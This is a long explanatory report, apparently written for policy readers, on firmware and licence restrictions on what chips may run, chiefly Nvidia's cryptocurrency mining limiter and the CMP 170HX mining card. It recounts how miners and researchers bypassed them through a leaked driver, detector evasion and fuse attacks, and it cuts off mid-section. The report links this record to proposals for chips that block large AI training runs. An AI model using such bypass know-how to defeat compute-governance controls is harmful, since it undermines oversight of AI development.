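# Commercial firmware restrictions on what chips may run, and how they were bypassed

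## What a workload restriction is and what counts as a bypass

A workload restriction stops or slows some uses of a computer chip that the chip is physically capable of. The restriction may be built into the chip, set by the software that runs it, or written only in a contract. Sellers mostly impose these restrictions for commercial reasons, since a company can sell one design at several prices if the cheaper versions do less. Nvidia, the leading designer of graphics and AI chips, slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. Intel has charged server customers for features already present in their processors, and IBM sells mainframe processors that may run only certain kinds of work. Owners and outside programmers have defeated some of these restrictions but not others. Their record now matters for public policy too, because some proposals for governing AI would require chips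 to block the training of models above a permitted scale.

### The parts of a graphics card

Most of the restrictions in this report apply to graphics processors (GPUs), which began as devices for drawing images and now do much of the arithmetic behind AI. A GPU's circuits are on a piece of silicon called a die, which holds many copies of one processing block that work in parallel. According to HWCooling's *Blackwell*, Nvidia's GB202 die has 192 blocks in twelve clusters of sixteen, and the RTX 5090 gaming card uses 170 of them. Manufacturers often use one die in several products. *Nvidia Blackwell RTX deep dive* reports that the RTX 5080 uses all 84 blocks of a smaller die, while the RTX 5070 Ti uses 70 blocks of the same die.

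Makers can make such differences permanent with fuses, which are on-chip elements that can be written only once. IEEE's *Chip Repair* describes a long-standing use in which the maker, after testing finds a defective unit, programs a fuse that isolates it and routes signals through a spare. Fuses can also permanently set which features a product has.

Firmware is software, stored on a device, that starts the device and manages it at a level below the operating system. It remains stored when the power is off, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that many devices never receive a firmware update in their lifetime. The driver is software on the host computer through which the operating system uses the device. Firmware and driver are less distinct on recent Nvidia cards. Some GPUs contain an extra processor that takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver, and according to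 *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's driver manual, the firmware for this processor comes with the driver. A file that governs the card is therefore on the owner's disk, where the owner can edit it.

A signature check keeps an edited firmware file from running. The maker computes a signature from the file and a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to test whether the signature fits the file. If anyone changes a single bit, the test fails, and nobody without the secret key can sign the changed version. The chip also needs its own way to recognise the maker's key, or an owner could sign with a different one. Firmware that must pass this test before the chip will run it is called signed firmware.

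Nvidia's cards apply the test in stages. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page describes the process on the Ampere generation and earlier. A small controller on the GPU starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. That code checks the most privileged firmware, which then checks the firmware that manages the GPU in ordinary use. The documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page covers the later Hopper and Blackwell generations, which have a dedicated security processor. This processor starts from its own read-only memory as soon as the card has power, and finishes starting up before the driver is ready to communicate with it. The driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a signature, a public key and a hash (a short digest of the file). The security processor,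 rather than the driver, verifies and starts that piece, which then verifies and loads the management firmware.

Such a chain starts with the root of trust, the part of a chip that must work correctly for any later security check to be reliable. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry says these components must be secure by design, because the rest of the system relies on them without checking them. A mistake in read-only code is a particular problem for a maker, who cannot rewrite that code on cards already sold.

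A signature check establishes where firmware came from and that nobody has altered it since. Signed firmware still passes the check if it contains a programming mistake that weakens a restriction. The check also doesn't cover anything outside the chain, such as an unsigned part of the driver. Some settings are designed to be changed without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation lists virtualisation mode and the configuration of links between GPUs among the settings that the security processor's interface can change on Hopper and Blackwell. A restriction stored as such a setting therefore depends on the rule about who may change it.

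### Four ways to impose a restriction

A seller can program a chip's firmware or driver to check for signs of a forbidden task, such as a pattern of calculations or memory use, and slow the chip when it finds them. Nvidia's mining limiter worked this way. Permitted work can run at full speed, but because the software relies on indirect signs, it can miss a disguised job or slow a permitted one.

Disabling a capability requires no such inference, because the seller switches off a unit or slows one type of calculation for every program, whatever its purpose. A fuse can do this permanently, and firmware or a driver can do it less permanently. Disabling a capability also slows or blocks permitted jobs that need it.

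Under an activation licence, the capability stays on the chip and a signed file or code switches it on. Gupta, Speiser and colleagues (2020) describe one such design in an Nvidia patent, *Secure reconfiguration of hardware device operating features*, though a patent is not evidence that Nvidia shipped it. Permanent fuses set the GPU's default mode. A security processor can override the default by writing to a "virtual fuse", a storage location that the computer's main processor cannot write to and that loses its contents when the power goes off. Before the override, the hardware checks the signature on the security processor's code, and that code checks the signature on a licence file. The sample licence permits gaming, professional visualisation and supercomputing modes, runs for about six months and carries an identifier for one chip. If verification fails, the chip falls back to the default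 mode, so an owner gains nothing by deleting or corrupting the licence.

The last way to restrict a workload is to forbid it by contract while leaving the chip able to run it. Nvidia's licence for its GeForce gaming software does not permit "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. Nvidia sells the hardware but only licenses the software, which the card needs to work. The licence ends automatically if the customer breaks its terms. It also forbids modifying or reverse engineering the software, so an owner who tampers with a technical check in the driver also breaks the contract.

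### Hard cases

Switching off a chip's faulty cores is not a workload restriction, because those cores could not do the work anyway and the rest of the chip still performs every type of task, only more slowly. *Integrated circuit configuration system and method* (Van Dyke, Montrym and colleagues, 2014), another Nvidia patent, describes disabling a defective unit and sending its work to similar units, so that the maker can sell a die it would otherwise discard, perhaps at a lower price.

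Makers sometimes switch off good cores too, to fill orders for the cheaper model, so one card may be missing only broken blocks while another of the same model is missing working ones. Switching off working blocks is product segmentation, which means selling the same or similar hardware at different prices by disabling features in the cheaper version. It is a workload restriction only if the loss affects some uses more than others. Van Dyke and colleagues usefully distinguish performance from functionality, but a large enough loss of speed in one kind of calculation can make a chip useless for that purpose even though it can still perform it.

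The same two questions apply to a power limit. If the limit matches what the card's cooling can handle, it is not a restriction, because the card as sold could not safely do more. A limit does count as a restriction if the maker sets it well below that point, at a level that games rarely reach and long computations reach constantly, because the hardware could do the work and the limit mainly affects one group of users.

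A licence clause with no technical check behind it fits the definition of a workload restriction least well, since the chip does the forbidden work at full speed for anyone who ignores the clause. It still counts because a contract can prevent a use by deterring people. A large company with auditors and a continuing need for Nvidia's goodwill may obey a clause that a hobbyist would ignore. The GeForce licence does not define a data centre, so it is also unclear which uses its clause covers. According to *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018), a spokesperson told The Register that most academic projects were too small to count and that Nvidia would work with users who were outside the terms.

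### Why sellers restrict hardware that already works

Economists use the term "damaged good" for a product that its maker has deliberately made worse. University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) retells the well-known case of a cheaper laser printer that IBM brought out in 1990, which ran at half the speed of the company's existing model. *PC Magazine* found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that IBM had added to slow the cheaper one down.

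An invented example shows how selling a restricted version of a chip can raise the seller's profit. A chip costs $300 to make. A research firm would pay up to $5,000 for it and a game player up to $700. If the seller can set only one price, the best is $5,000, which earns $4,700 from the firm and leaves the player without a chip. Now the seller adds a gaming version that is slow at the calculations the firm needs. The player does not notice the difference and would still pay $700, but the firm would pay only $800. The seller charges $650 for the gaming version and $4,800 for the full one. The firm still chooses the full version because its price is $200 below the most the firm would pay, while the gaming version's is only $150 below. The player now has a chip, the firm pays $200 less than before, and the seller's profit rises to $4,850. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) argued in *Damaged Goods*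 that intentional damage can leave nobody worse off. With other numbers, some buyers lose.

To be profitable, a restriction must remove a larger share of the chip's value for the buyer who would pay more for the full version. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, uses the word "crimping" for selling two versions that differ only in disabled features, and finds that it is unprofitable if the damaged version is worth the same proportion of the full version to everyone. Suppose the cheaper chip were worth half as much as the full chip to both of the invented buyers, $350 to the player and $2,500 to the firm. At a price of $350, the firm would gain $2,150 by buying the cheaper chip, so the seller could charge no more than $2,850 for the full one, and total profit would fall to $2,600. Chip sellers therefore have a reason to restrict particular workloads instead of slowing everything evenly.

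It also gives the firm a reason to break the restriction. If the firm can turn a $650 gaming chip into a full one, it saves $4,150, and the seller's profit on the two sales drops to $700. Real gaps can be larger. When Nvidia introduced the data-centre clause, Morris put the price of a high-end GeForce card at upwards of $700 and that of the Tesla V100, a data-centre processor, at nearly $10,000, though the V100 was a more capable chip, not the same chip with a limit removed. Nvidia instead justified the clause by saying that consumer cards are not built for the heat and demands of a data centre. That may be part of the reason, but it does not easily explain the exception for blockchain work, which also uses a lot of power.

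### Bypasses and how to measure them

A bypass is any way of putting hardware to a restricted use without the seller's permission. It is full if the owner gets everything the hardware could deliver, and partial if the restriction still limits part of that. Using a card in a data centre in breach of its licence is a full bypass that requires no technical skill. Buying the activation licence is not a bypass, because the seller has agreed to the use.

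How far a bypass spreads depends on whether the work must be repeated for each chip. Schneier's *Class Breaks* illustrates this with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock, however, may let an attacker make a key card that opens every door, then publish the method for people with no skill. Applied to chips, a class break is a bypass that, once found, works on every unit of a model. An altered driver that anyone can copy would be a class break. Modifying a card's circuit board is a per-unit bypass, even when everyone knows how to do it. The design of a restriction can affect which kind of bypass is possible. Gupta and colleagues allow a licence to name either a single chip or a whole class of devices, and a leaked licence for a class would work for every owner of a device in that class.

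Schneier adds that attackers go on exploiting a class break until someone fixes it. A bypass of a workload restriction is harder to fix than an ordinary security flaw. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), treats firmware protection as a service to the computer's users, who would suffer if an attacker damaged the firmware and so have good reason to install a repair. An owner who wants to escape a restriction has physical possession of the chip, can work on it for years and may decline the update.

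Durability is how long, and for what share of units, a restriction keeps its intended effect. Measuring it takes four quantities.

- **Time to first bypass** runs from the first sale to the first working demonstration. Usually only public demonstrations leave a date, so the figure may overstate how long a restriction really held.
- **Performance regained** is the part of the lost speed that the bypass restores. If R is the restricted speed, F the full speed and B the speed after the bypass, it equals (B − R) / (F − R). A chip held to 50 units of work per second out of a possible 100, and brought back to 80, has regained 60 percent.
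- **Cost per unit** has a fixed part, which is the expense of finding the method divided by the number of chips that use it, and a part that recurs for each chip, including labour, parts, ruined cards and lost support. A method that costs $500,000 to find and $50 to apply comes to $500,050 for one chip and $100 each for 10,000.
- **Share of units affected** can mean the share on which the method works or the share whose owners actually use it. A class break may reach every unit of a model on the first count and few on the second.

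These numbers are hard to interpret without some idea of how much people wanted the restricted use. A lock that nobody attacked may be strong, or it may have protected little of value. The informative cases are those where a bypass was worth a lot of money to people with the skill to attempt it. They help show whether a seller can prevent owners from using a chip for work they badly want to do.

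## Recognising a forbidden workload: Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter was meant to slow cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards without slowing other programs. It first appeared in the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021 at $329, during a shortage that had miners and gamers competing for cards. Nvidia intended the limiter to roughly halve the card's mining rate for Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on GPUs. The company produced three versions of the limiter and withdrew it in October 2022, a month after Ethereum mining ended.

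### Why Ethereum mining was easy to recognise

Ethereum is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep jointly. Until September 2022, the network used a contest called proof of work to choose who could add the next batch of transactions. A miner put the proposed batch and a trial number through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random, and kept changing the trial number in search of an output below a target, which earned new coins. Every trial had the same tiny chance of winning, so a miner's expected income was proportional to the number of trials per second, known as the hash rate. Gaming cards managed tens of millions of trials per second, or tens of megahashes per second (MH/s).

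Ethereum's designers wanted to make special mining chips hard to build, so they used a hash function called Ethash that depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Each hash requires 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total, from a table of several gigabytes, and the result of one read determines the location of the next. The table is too large for the small, fast memory on the GPU die, so most reads go to the card's separate memory chips, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The RTX 3080 Ti, a high-end card of the same generation, can move about 912 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, which limits it to roughly 111 million hashes per second (MH/s) unless the owner speeds up the memory.

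In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, Smith (2021) called Ethereum mining "a very distinct workload" because memory speed limits it and it consists almost entirely of random reads. That made it easy to tell apart from games and even from other kinds of computation. Mining also runs for days without a pause, while a game's load changes from scene to scene.

Miners couldn't disguise the calculation by changing it, because other computers on the network recomputed every winning hash and rejected any that came from a different function. Nvidia therefore had only one public algorithm to detect.

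### What Nvidia stated and what outsiders inferred

Nvidia published very little about how the limiter worked. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the company's announcement of 18 February 2021, states that the RTX 3060's drivers "detect specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent, but it does not list the attributes. It also introduced CMP, a separate line of cards for professional miners.

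If the limiter were only driver code, an owner might edit it out or install a different driver. Nvidia's spokesperson Brian Del Rizzo addressed this the next day in a tweet reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021). He wrote that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's own firmware prevented its removal. A handshake is an exchange in which components check one another before working together. Nvidia did not explain what the three components exchanged.

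According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia first told the magazine that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then sent a revised statement that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". Neither statement rules out a mining program that leaves the limiter in place and avoids triggering it, which is how miners later regained much of their speed.

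The rest of what is publicly known comes from journalists and miners. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, wrote that the handshake relied on signature checks for the driver and the card firmware. The limiter seems to have checked for signs of a miner's computer as well as signs of mining. Miners often connect many cards to one machine through narrow, single-lane links and attach no monitors to them. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that the software checked for the narrow links and the missing monitors. Outsiders learned about these extra checks only because Nvidia accidentally disabled the main one.

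### The signed driver that lacked the limit

The first report of a bypass, in early March 2021, was wrong. Miners had reached high hash rates on the RTX 3060, but they were mining a different coin and had not defeated the limiter, which targeted Ethereum. Notebookcheck's *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060's Etherium mining limit has been bypassed* identifies the coin as Conflux, while Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, names Ravencoin in connection with such reports.

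A real bypass followed on 15 March, 18 days after the card went on sale. The Japanese site PC Watch reported that some miners had removed the limit by combining a test version of Nvidia's driver (470.05) with altered card firmware. Andreas Schilling of the German site HardwareLuxx then tested different combinations of driver and firmware. Tyson reports that the card mined at 21.7 MH/s with the ordinary driver and firmware, 35 with the test driver and altered firmware, and 41 with the test driver and ordinary firmware. The altered firmware was therefore unnecessary and reduced the mining speed. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a similar test on another maker's card, which went from just under 22 MH/s to just under 42 when the reviewers changed only the driver.

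Nvidia confirmed that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations. It withdrew the download, but the driver had already reached developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, so nobody had to forge a signature or break the handshake. As Smith pointed out, the driver had no expiry date, so existing copies would keep working indefinitely.

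This was a class break that the seller itself released, but it had limits. The driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and testers found that it removed the limit from only one card per computer. The checks on the link and the monitor still worked, at least for a while. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Anti-Mining Feature Bypassed by HDMI Dummy Plug*, by AleksandarK, reports how the monitor check failed. The software could not distinguish a real monitor from a plug that imitates its electrical signals, so a miner could pass the check cheaply and without losing any mining speed.

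Nvidia could not undo the mistake on cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. On 29 April it announced that RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May would need driver 466.27 or a newer one. Despite its lower number, 466.27 was newer than 470.05, so the faulty driver would not run on the revised cards. Nvidia did not explain how it enforced the rule. Smith made an educated guess that Nvidia had blown one or two fuses on the new chips so that they would not run older card firmware. The newer firmware would then not work with older drivers, and the driver would apply the limit. igor'sLAB reported that the revised chip had its own designation, GA106-302, but that customers could not easily tell which chip they had until they installed the card.

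### Lite Hash Rate spreads to other cards

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said the cards would ship in late May and be labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on boxes and in shop listings. Cards that people had already bought kept their full hash rate. Smith suspected that Nvidia had legal reasons for the label, since these models were first sold without a limit and buyers might otherwise expect the old mining performance.

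Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) lists the versions of the limiter, which Nvidia did not print on the boxes. The first appeared in the original RTX 3060. The second covered the revised RTX 3060, the newly limited cards, and the RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti, which were sold only with the limiter. The third arrived in 2022 with the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, the most expensive card in the original range. Smith attributed this to the card's price making it less attractive to miners.

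### Mining programs that evaded the detector

No public program bypassed the second version, even partly, until 15 August 2021, when the developers of the mining program NBMiner released an update for limited cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021), the update raised Ethereum mining from 50 percent of the full rate to between 68 and 70 percent. It came eleven weeks after the limited cards began to ship. Private mining groups had claimed earlier successes.

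UNIKO's Hardware's *NBMiner 新版可解鎖 NVIDIA RTX 30 LHR 系列顯卡 ETH 算力約 70%* reports that the Hong Kong site HKEPC measured 55.07 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti with the previous version of NBMiner and 72.23 MH/s with the new one. When the tester aimed only slightly higher, the driver detected the mining and slowed the card. One would expect this if the detector had a threshold and NBMiner kept the signs of mining just below it, but neither Nvidia nor NBMiner's developers published enough to confirm this. According to the same report, the method did not work on one driver release, but miners could use a different one.

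In October another program, T-Rex, used the rest of the card's capacity by mining a second coin alongside Ethereum. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia LHR swerved by software with 'dual mining option'*, reported on 8 October that up to 30 percent of the card could go to Ethereum and the remaining 70 percent to a coin such as Ergo, Ravencoin or Conflux. The proportions could not be reversed. Thubron (2021), in *New software circumvents Nvidia's LHR limiter by dual mining*, gives rates of 35.4 MH/s on Ethereum and 183.3 MH/s on Ergo for an overclocked RTX 3080 Ti. The rates can't be added because a hash takes a different amount of work for each coin.

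Mining two coins also meant storing two large tables in the card's memory. Ethereum and Ergo together needed 8 gigabytes, and some other pairs needed more than 10, which ruled out the RTX 3070 and 3060 Ti.

Dual mining was a full bypass in the sense that it used all of the card's capacity. But it mined less Ethereum than NBMiner did, and Ethereum was the coin most miners wanted.

Sources disagree about how far the limiter affected other coins. HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* states that a limited card could not devote its full mining power to any single coin, and gives Ravencoin as an example. In May 2022, KitGuru also mentioned blocks on other algorithms. But PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) states that some alternatives "were mineable at full pace". Later versions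 of the limiter probably covered several algorithms but not all.

### The Lapsus$ theft and demand

On 23 February 2022, intruders broke into Nvidia's systems. Arghire, in *NVIDIA Confirms Employee Credentials Stolen in Cyberattack*, quotes the company confirming that they took employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak it. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had taken one terabyte of data. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel, later described the group as loosely organised, with eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them juveniles. The board received no evidence that any state was behind the group.

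In a message reproduced in Ducklin's *Ransomware with a difference* (2022), Lapsus$ told Nvidia to issue new firmware for all its 30-series cards and "remove every lhr limitations", or it would publish a folder of hardware files. It then also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers permanently open source by 4 March, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* (2022). Lapsus$ also claimed to be selling its own program for removing the limiter. Ducklin pointed out that this business would have collapsed if Nvidia had given in.

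Nvidia kept the limiter for another seven months, and there is no public evidence that the group's own bypass worked. Scepticism was reasonable at the time because, as Sims notes in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, another supposed unlocker had turned out to be malware only a week earlier. The theft did show a risk that a better detector would not have removed. If a limiter depends on miners not knowing which signs it uses, miners who obtain its source code can see what to change. A leaked signing key would be worse, since anyone who had it could sign a driver with no limiter.

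### The full unlock and Nvidia's withdrawal

On 7 May 2022, ten weeks after the theft, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored the full Ethereum mining rate on cards with the second version of the limiter. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) describes NiceHash as the first to do this. The Polish site Benchmark.pl verified that the software worked, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. It worked only on Windows and only for the Ethash algorithm, and a few owners of the RTX 3060 reported no improvement.

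Nothing published establishes a link between the unlock and the stolen files. KitGuru reported that NiceHash did not explain its method, probably so that competitors could not copy it. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which check failed. NiceHash may have found a way to mine at full speed without triggering the detector, or a way to stop the limiter from acting. The first seems more likely, since NiceHash's earlier software had partly evaded the limiter and the new release was again a mining program, not an altered driver.

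The third version of the limiter lasted only a few months. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reports that on 19 May NiceHash released an update that reached 90 percent of the full mining rate on the two cards with that version.

Ethereum gave up proof of work on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, so GPUs could no longer mine it. Four weeks later Nvidia released driver 522.25, which no longer limited mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) points out that the release notes did not mention the change. The owner of an RTX 3080 Ti found that the card's mining rate had doubled to 112 MH/s. PC Gamer tested the same model on Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with a nearly identical algorithm, and saw its rate rise from 75 to 103 MH/s. The old rate was 73 percent of the new one instead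 of half, probably because the magazine's mining program was already evading part of the limit.

| Date | Event | Ethereum rate | What kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2021 | Driver 470.05 reported to remove the limit on the RTX 3060 | About 41 MH/s, up from 21.7 | Seller's own mistake |
| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner update | 68–70% of the full rate | Evasion of the detector |
| 8 October 2021 | T-Rex reported to mine two coins at once | About 30%, with the rest of the card on another coin | Evasion of the detector |
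| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash unlock of the second version | 100% | Probably evasion; method unpublished |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash unlock of the third version | 90% | Probably evasion; method unpublished |
| 13 October 2022 | Driver 522.25 reported to lack the limiter | Full rate, but Ethereum mining had ended | Withdrawal by the seller |

### Telling forbidden from permitted work

Nvidia seems to have largely avoided false positives, where a detector slows down a permitted job. The company told reviewers that limited cards were otherwise identical in games and computation, and by May 2021 Smith had not seen the limiter trigger in any other use of the RTX 3060. Smith's observation covers only the programs one reviewer ran. Scientific or database software that makes random reads from a large table for hours would be a harder test than a game.

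Even a very low error rate would have caused trouble at Nvidia's scale. Suppose 950,000 people use limited cards only for permitted work, and each runs 300 sessions a year. If the detector wrongly triggers in one session out of 10,000, it slows 28,500 sessions every year. Affected customers' games or projects would run badly for no reason they could identify, and some would return the card. A seller therefore has to require strong signs of mining before slowing the chip, so miners who can keep those signs weak may avoid the limit.

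Miners can do this because they choose the program. A detector can use only what it can measure while the program runs, such as the pattern of memory reads, the mix of instructions, how long the load lasts and what is connected to the card. Miners can easily fake a monitor without lowering the hash rate, and they can reorder instructions wherever another order gives the same result at the same speed. But every hash needs its 8,192 bytes from the big table, so hiding those reads means making fewer of them or mixing them with other work, and either choice reduces the amount of Ethereum mined.

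The partial bypasses fit this account well. NBMiner's users gave up about 30 percent of the full rate, and T-Rex's users gave up about 70 percent in exchange for mining another coin. NiceHash's unlock fits less well because it didn't reduce speed. Either the second version of the limiter depended on some feature that miners could change without slowing down, or NiceHash found a weakness elsewhere in the software. A detector that reliably measured total memory traffic should have caught a card mining at the full rate, whatever the program looked like.

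Owners also had the advantage of knowing when an attempt had failed, because the hash rate dropped suddenly when the detector triggered. A developer could therefore alter the program and try again in private as often as necessary. HKEPC's tester found the approximate threshold on one card this way. Once one developer had a working program, everyone else could download it.

Miners could decline any new driver, and Nvidia's most effective fix, requiring a minimum driver version, applied only to cards it had not yet shipped. The handshake did not help, because it protected the detector only from alteration, and an unaltered detector can still misclassify a program.

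The case for detection is stronger than the final outcome suggests. From August 2021 to May 2022, the best public programs reached only about 70 percent of full speed when mining Ethereum alone, even though their developers had customers who would have benefited immediately from anything better. Nine months is a long time for a software limit on a mass-market product to last. But Nvidia only had to detect one public algorithm that users could not modify, which is about as easy a target as a detector could have.

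### Performance regained on an RTX 3080 Ti

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives 117 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti after NiceHash's unlock, compared with 85 to 88 MH/s for the partial bypasses before it. If the limiter held the card to exactly half of its full rate, the restricted speed R was 58.5 MH/s and the full speed F was 117. The formula from the previous section, (B − R) / (F − R), then gives the share of the lost performance that the partial bypasses restored:

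- at 85 MH/s, (85 − 58.5) / (117 − 58.5) = 45 percent
- at 88 MH/s, (88 − 58.5) / (117 − 58.5) = 50 percent

Press reports of a "70 percent unlock" can mislead. A card running at 70 percent of its full rate has regained only 40 percent of what the limiter took away, because it would have run at 50 percent without any bypass.

The 117 MH/s figure is also a little above what the card can do at its standard settings. At 8,192 bytes per hash, it requires about 958 gigabytes of memory traffic per second, more than the standard 912. Tom's Hardware says that mining rates like this usually come from cards whose owners have raised the memory speed. The 103 MH/s that PC Gamer reported after the limiter was removed is closer to what an untuned card would achieve. For this reason, a single calculation should not mix rates from different tests.

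### How much mining the limiter prevented

These dates can be used to estimate the share of a card's possible Ethereum output that the limiter removed. Suppose a miner started using a card with the second version of the limiter on 31 May 2021, shortly after such cards began to ship, and kept it running for 472 days, until the Merge on 15 September 2022. The card would have run at 50 percent of full speed for the first 76 days, until NBMiner's update, then at 70 percent for 265 days, until NiceHash's unlock, and at full speed for the last 131 days.

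The lost output equals 117.5 days of full-speed mining (76 × 0.5 + 265 × 0.3). That is 24.9 percent of the 472 days, so the limiter removed about a quarter of what the card could have mined. With the RTX 3080 Ti's own figures of 85 to 88 MH/s for the middle period, the loss is 22 to 23 percent.

The same method gives quite different results for the other two versions. The first row below is for an original RTX 3060 used alone in a Windows computer, where driver 470.05 worked. The last row assumes a purchase at the end of January 2022.

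| Card and start date | Days at 50% | Days partly unlocked | Days at full rate | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, first version, 25 February 2021 | 18 | 0 | 549 | 1.6% |
| Second version, 31 May 2021 | 76 | 265 at 70% | 131 | 24.9% |
| Third version, 31 January 2022 | 108 | 119 at 90% | 0 | 29.0% |

These estimates assume that the miner adopted each bypass on the day it became public, that the bypass worked on the card in question and that the card ran without stopping. They count hashes, ignore the changing value of the coins and treat the second coin in dual mining as worthless. Counting a card that mined two coins as fully used from 8 October 2021 lowers the loss for the second version to 11.5 percent. That figure certainly understates lost income, because miners would not have wanted the full unlock so much if the other coins had been equally profitable.

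A miner who never changed software lost the full 50 percent. Nobody has published how many miners switched, so the average loss across all miners with second-version cards is known only to be between 25 and 50 percent. If half of them had kept up with every bypass and the others had used none, the average would have been about 37 percent.

The limiter's effect on Ethereum mining as a whole was much smaller than any of these figures, because Nvidia had been selling the RTX 3080 and 3070 without a limit since the autumn of 2020, never limited the RTX 3090, and could not limit cards made by its competitor AMD.

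## Disabling part of a chip: the CMP 170HX mining card and the RTX 5090 D

A seller can restrict a chip by disabling part of it, without having to work out what each program is for. Nvidia did this with the CMP 170HX, a mining card from 2021 that uses the same die as the A100, then the company's best data-centre processor. Nvidia slowed the arithmetic that AI uses most, hid most of the memory and cut the card's connections to other chips. Ethereum mining did not need any of these capabilities. The first public workaround came after about two years and recovered only part of the lost speed. The other restrictions mostly held until 2026, when researchers defeated first the firmware that enforced them and then the underlying fuses. Nvidia made a much milder cut to the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, to comply with a US export rule.

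### A data-centre chip sold for mining

The A100 and the CMP 170HX use the same die, the GA100. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, writes that the die has 128 processing blocks and appears in almost twenty Nvidia products. Nvidia enabled 108 blocks on the A100 and 70 on the CMP 170HX. According to Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, the mining card came out in the third quarter of 2021 and cost about $4,000 to $5,000.

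The CMP 170HX was very good at mining. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* put its rate at about 165 MH/s while drawing 250 watts. At 8,192 bytes per hash, the card's memory bandwidth of 1,493 gigabytes per second would allow at most 182 MH/s. Nvidia had restricted almost everything on the card except its memory speed.

| Feature | A100 (40 GB version) | CMP 170HX as sold |
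|---|---|---|
| Processing blocks enabled | 108 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| Multiply-add speed, 32-bit numbers | 19.5 TFLOPS | 0.39 TFLOPS |
| Usable memory | 40 GB | 8 or 10 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,555 GB/s | 1,493 GB/s |
| Connection to the computer | PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | PCIe 1.0, 4 lanes |
| NVLink | Yes | No |

One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. PCIe is the standard connection between a card and the rest of the computer, and NVLink is Nvidia's much faster direct link between GPUs.

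The fullest early description of the card is *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review by the blogger niconiconi with tests from October 2023. The reviewer found two limits on the PCIe connection. The chip or its firmware limited each lane to the oldest and slowest PCIe speed, and Nvidia had left small capacitors off the circuit board, which disabled 12 of the 16 lanes. Together, these limits reduced the transfer speed to 0.85 gigabytes per second. The board had the metal contacts for NVLink but none of the other parts. The rest of the board matched the A100's leaked circuit diagrams so closely that the reviewer used them to repair a broken card.

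Some of the missing blocks could have been faulty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes the CMP 170HX as a use for defective or lower-quality GA100 dies that did not qualify for the A100. But when Kate re-enabled every working block, her cards had about 120 to 126 of them. Defects therefore explain only about two to eight of the 58 disabled blocks on each card, and Nvidia disabled at least 50 working blocks for product segmentation.

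### Why slowing one instruction was enough

Multiply-add is the calculation a × b + c. Modern processors have a single instruction for it, called fused multiply-add, which does both steps in the time of one and rounds the result once instead of twice.

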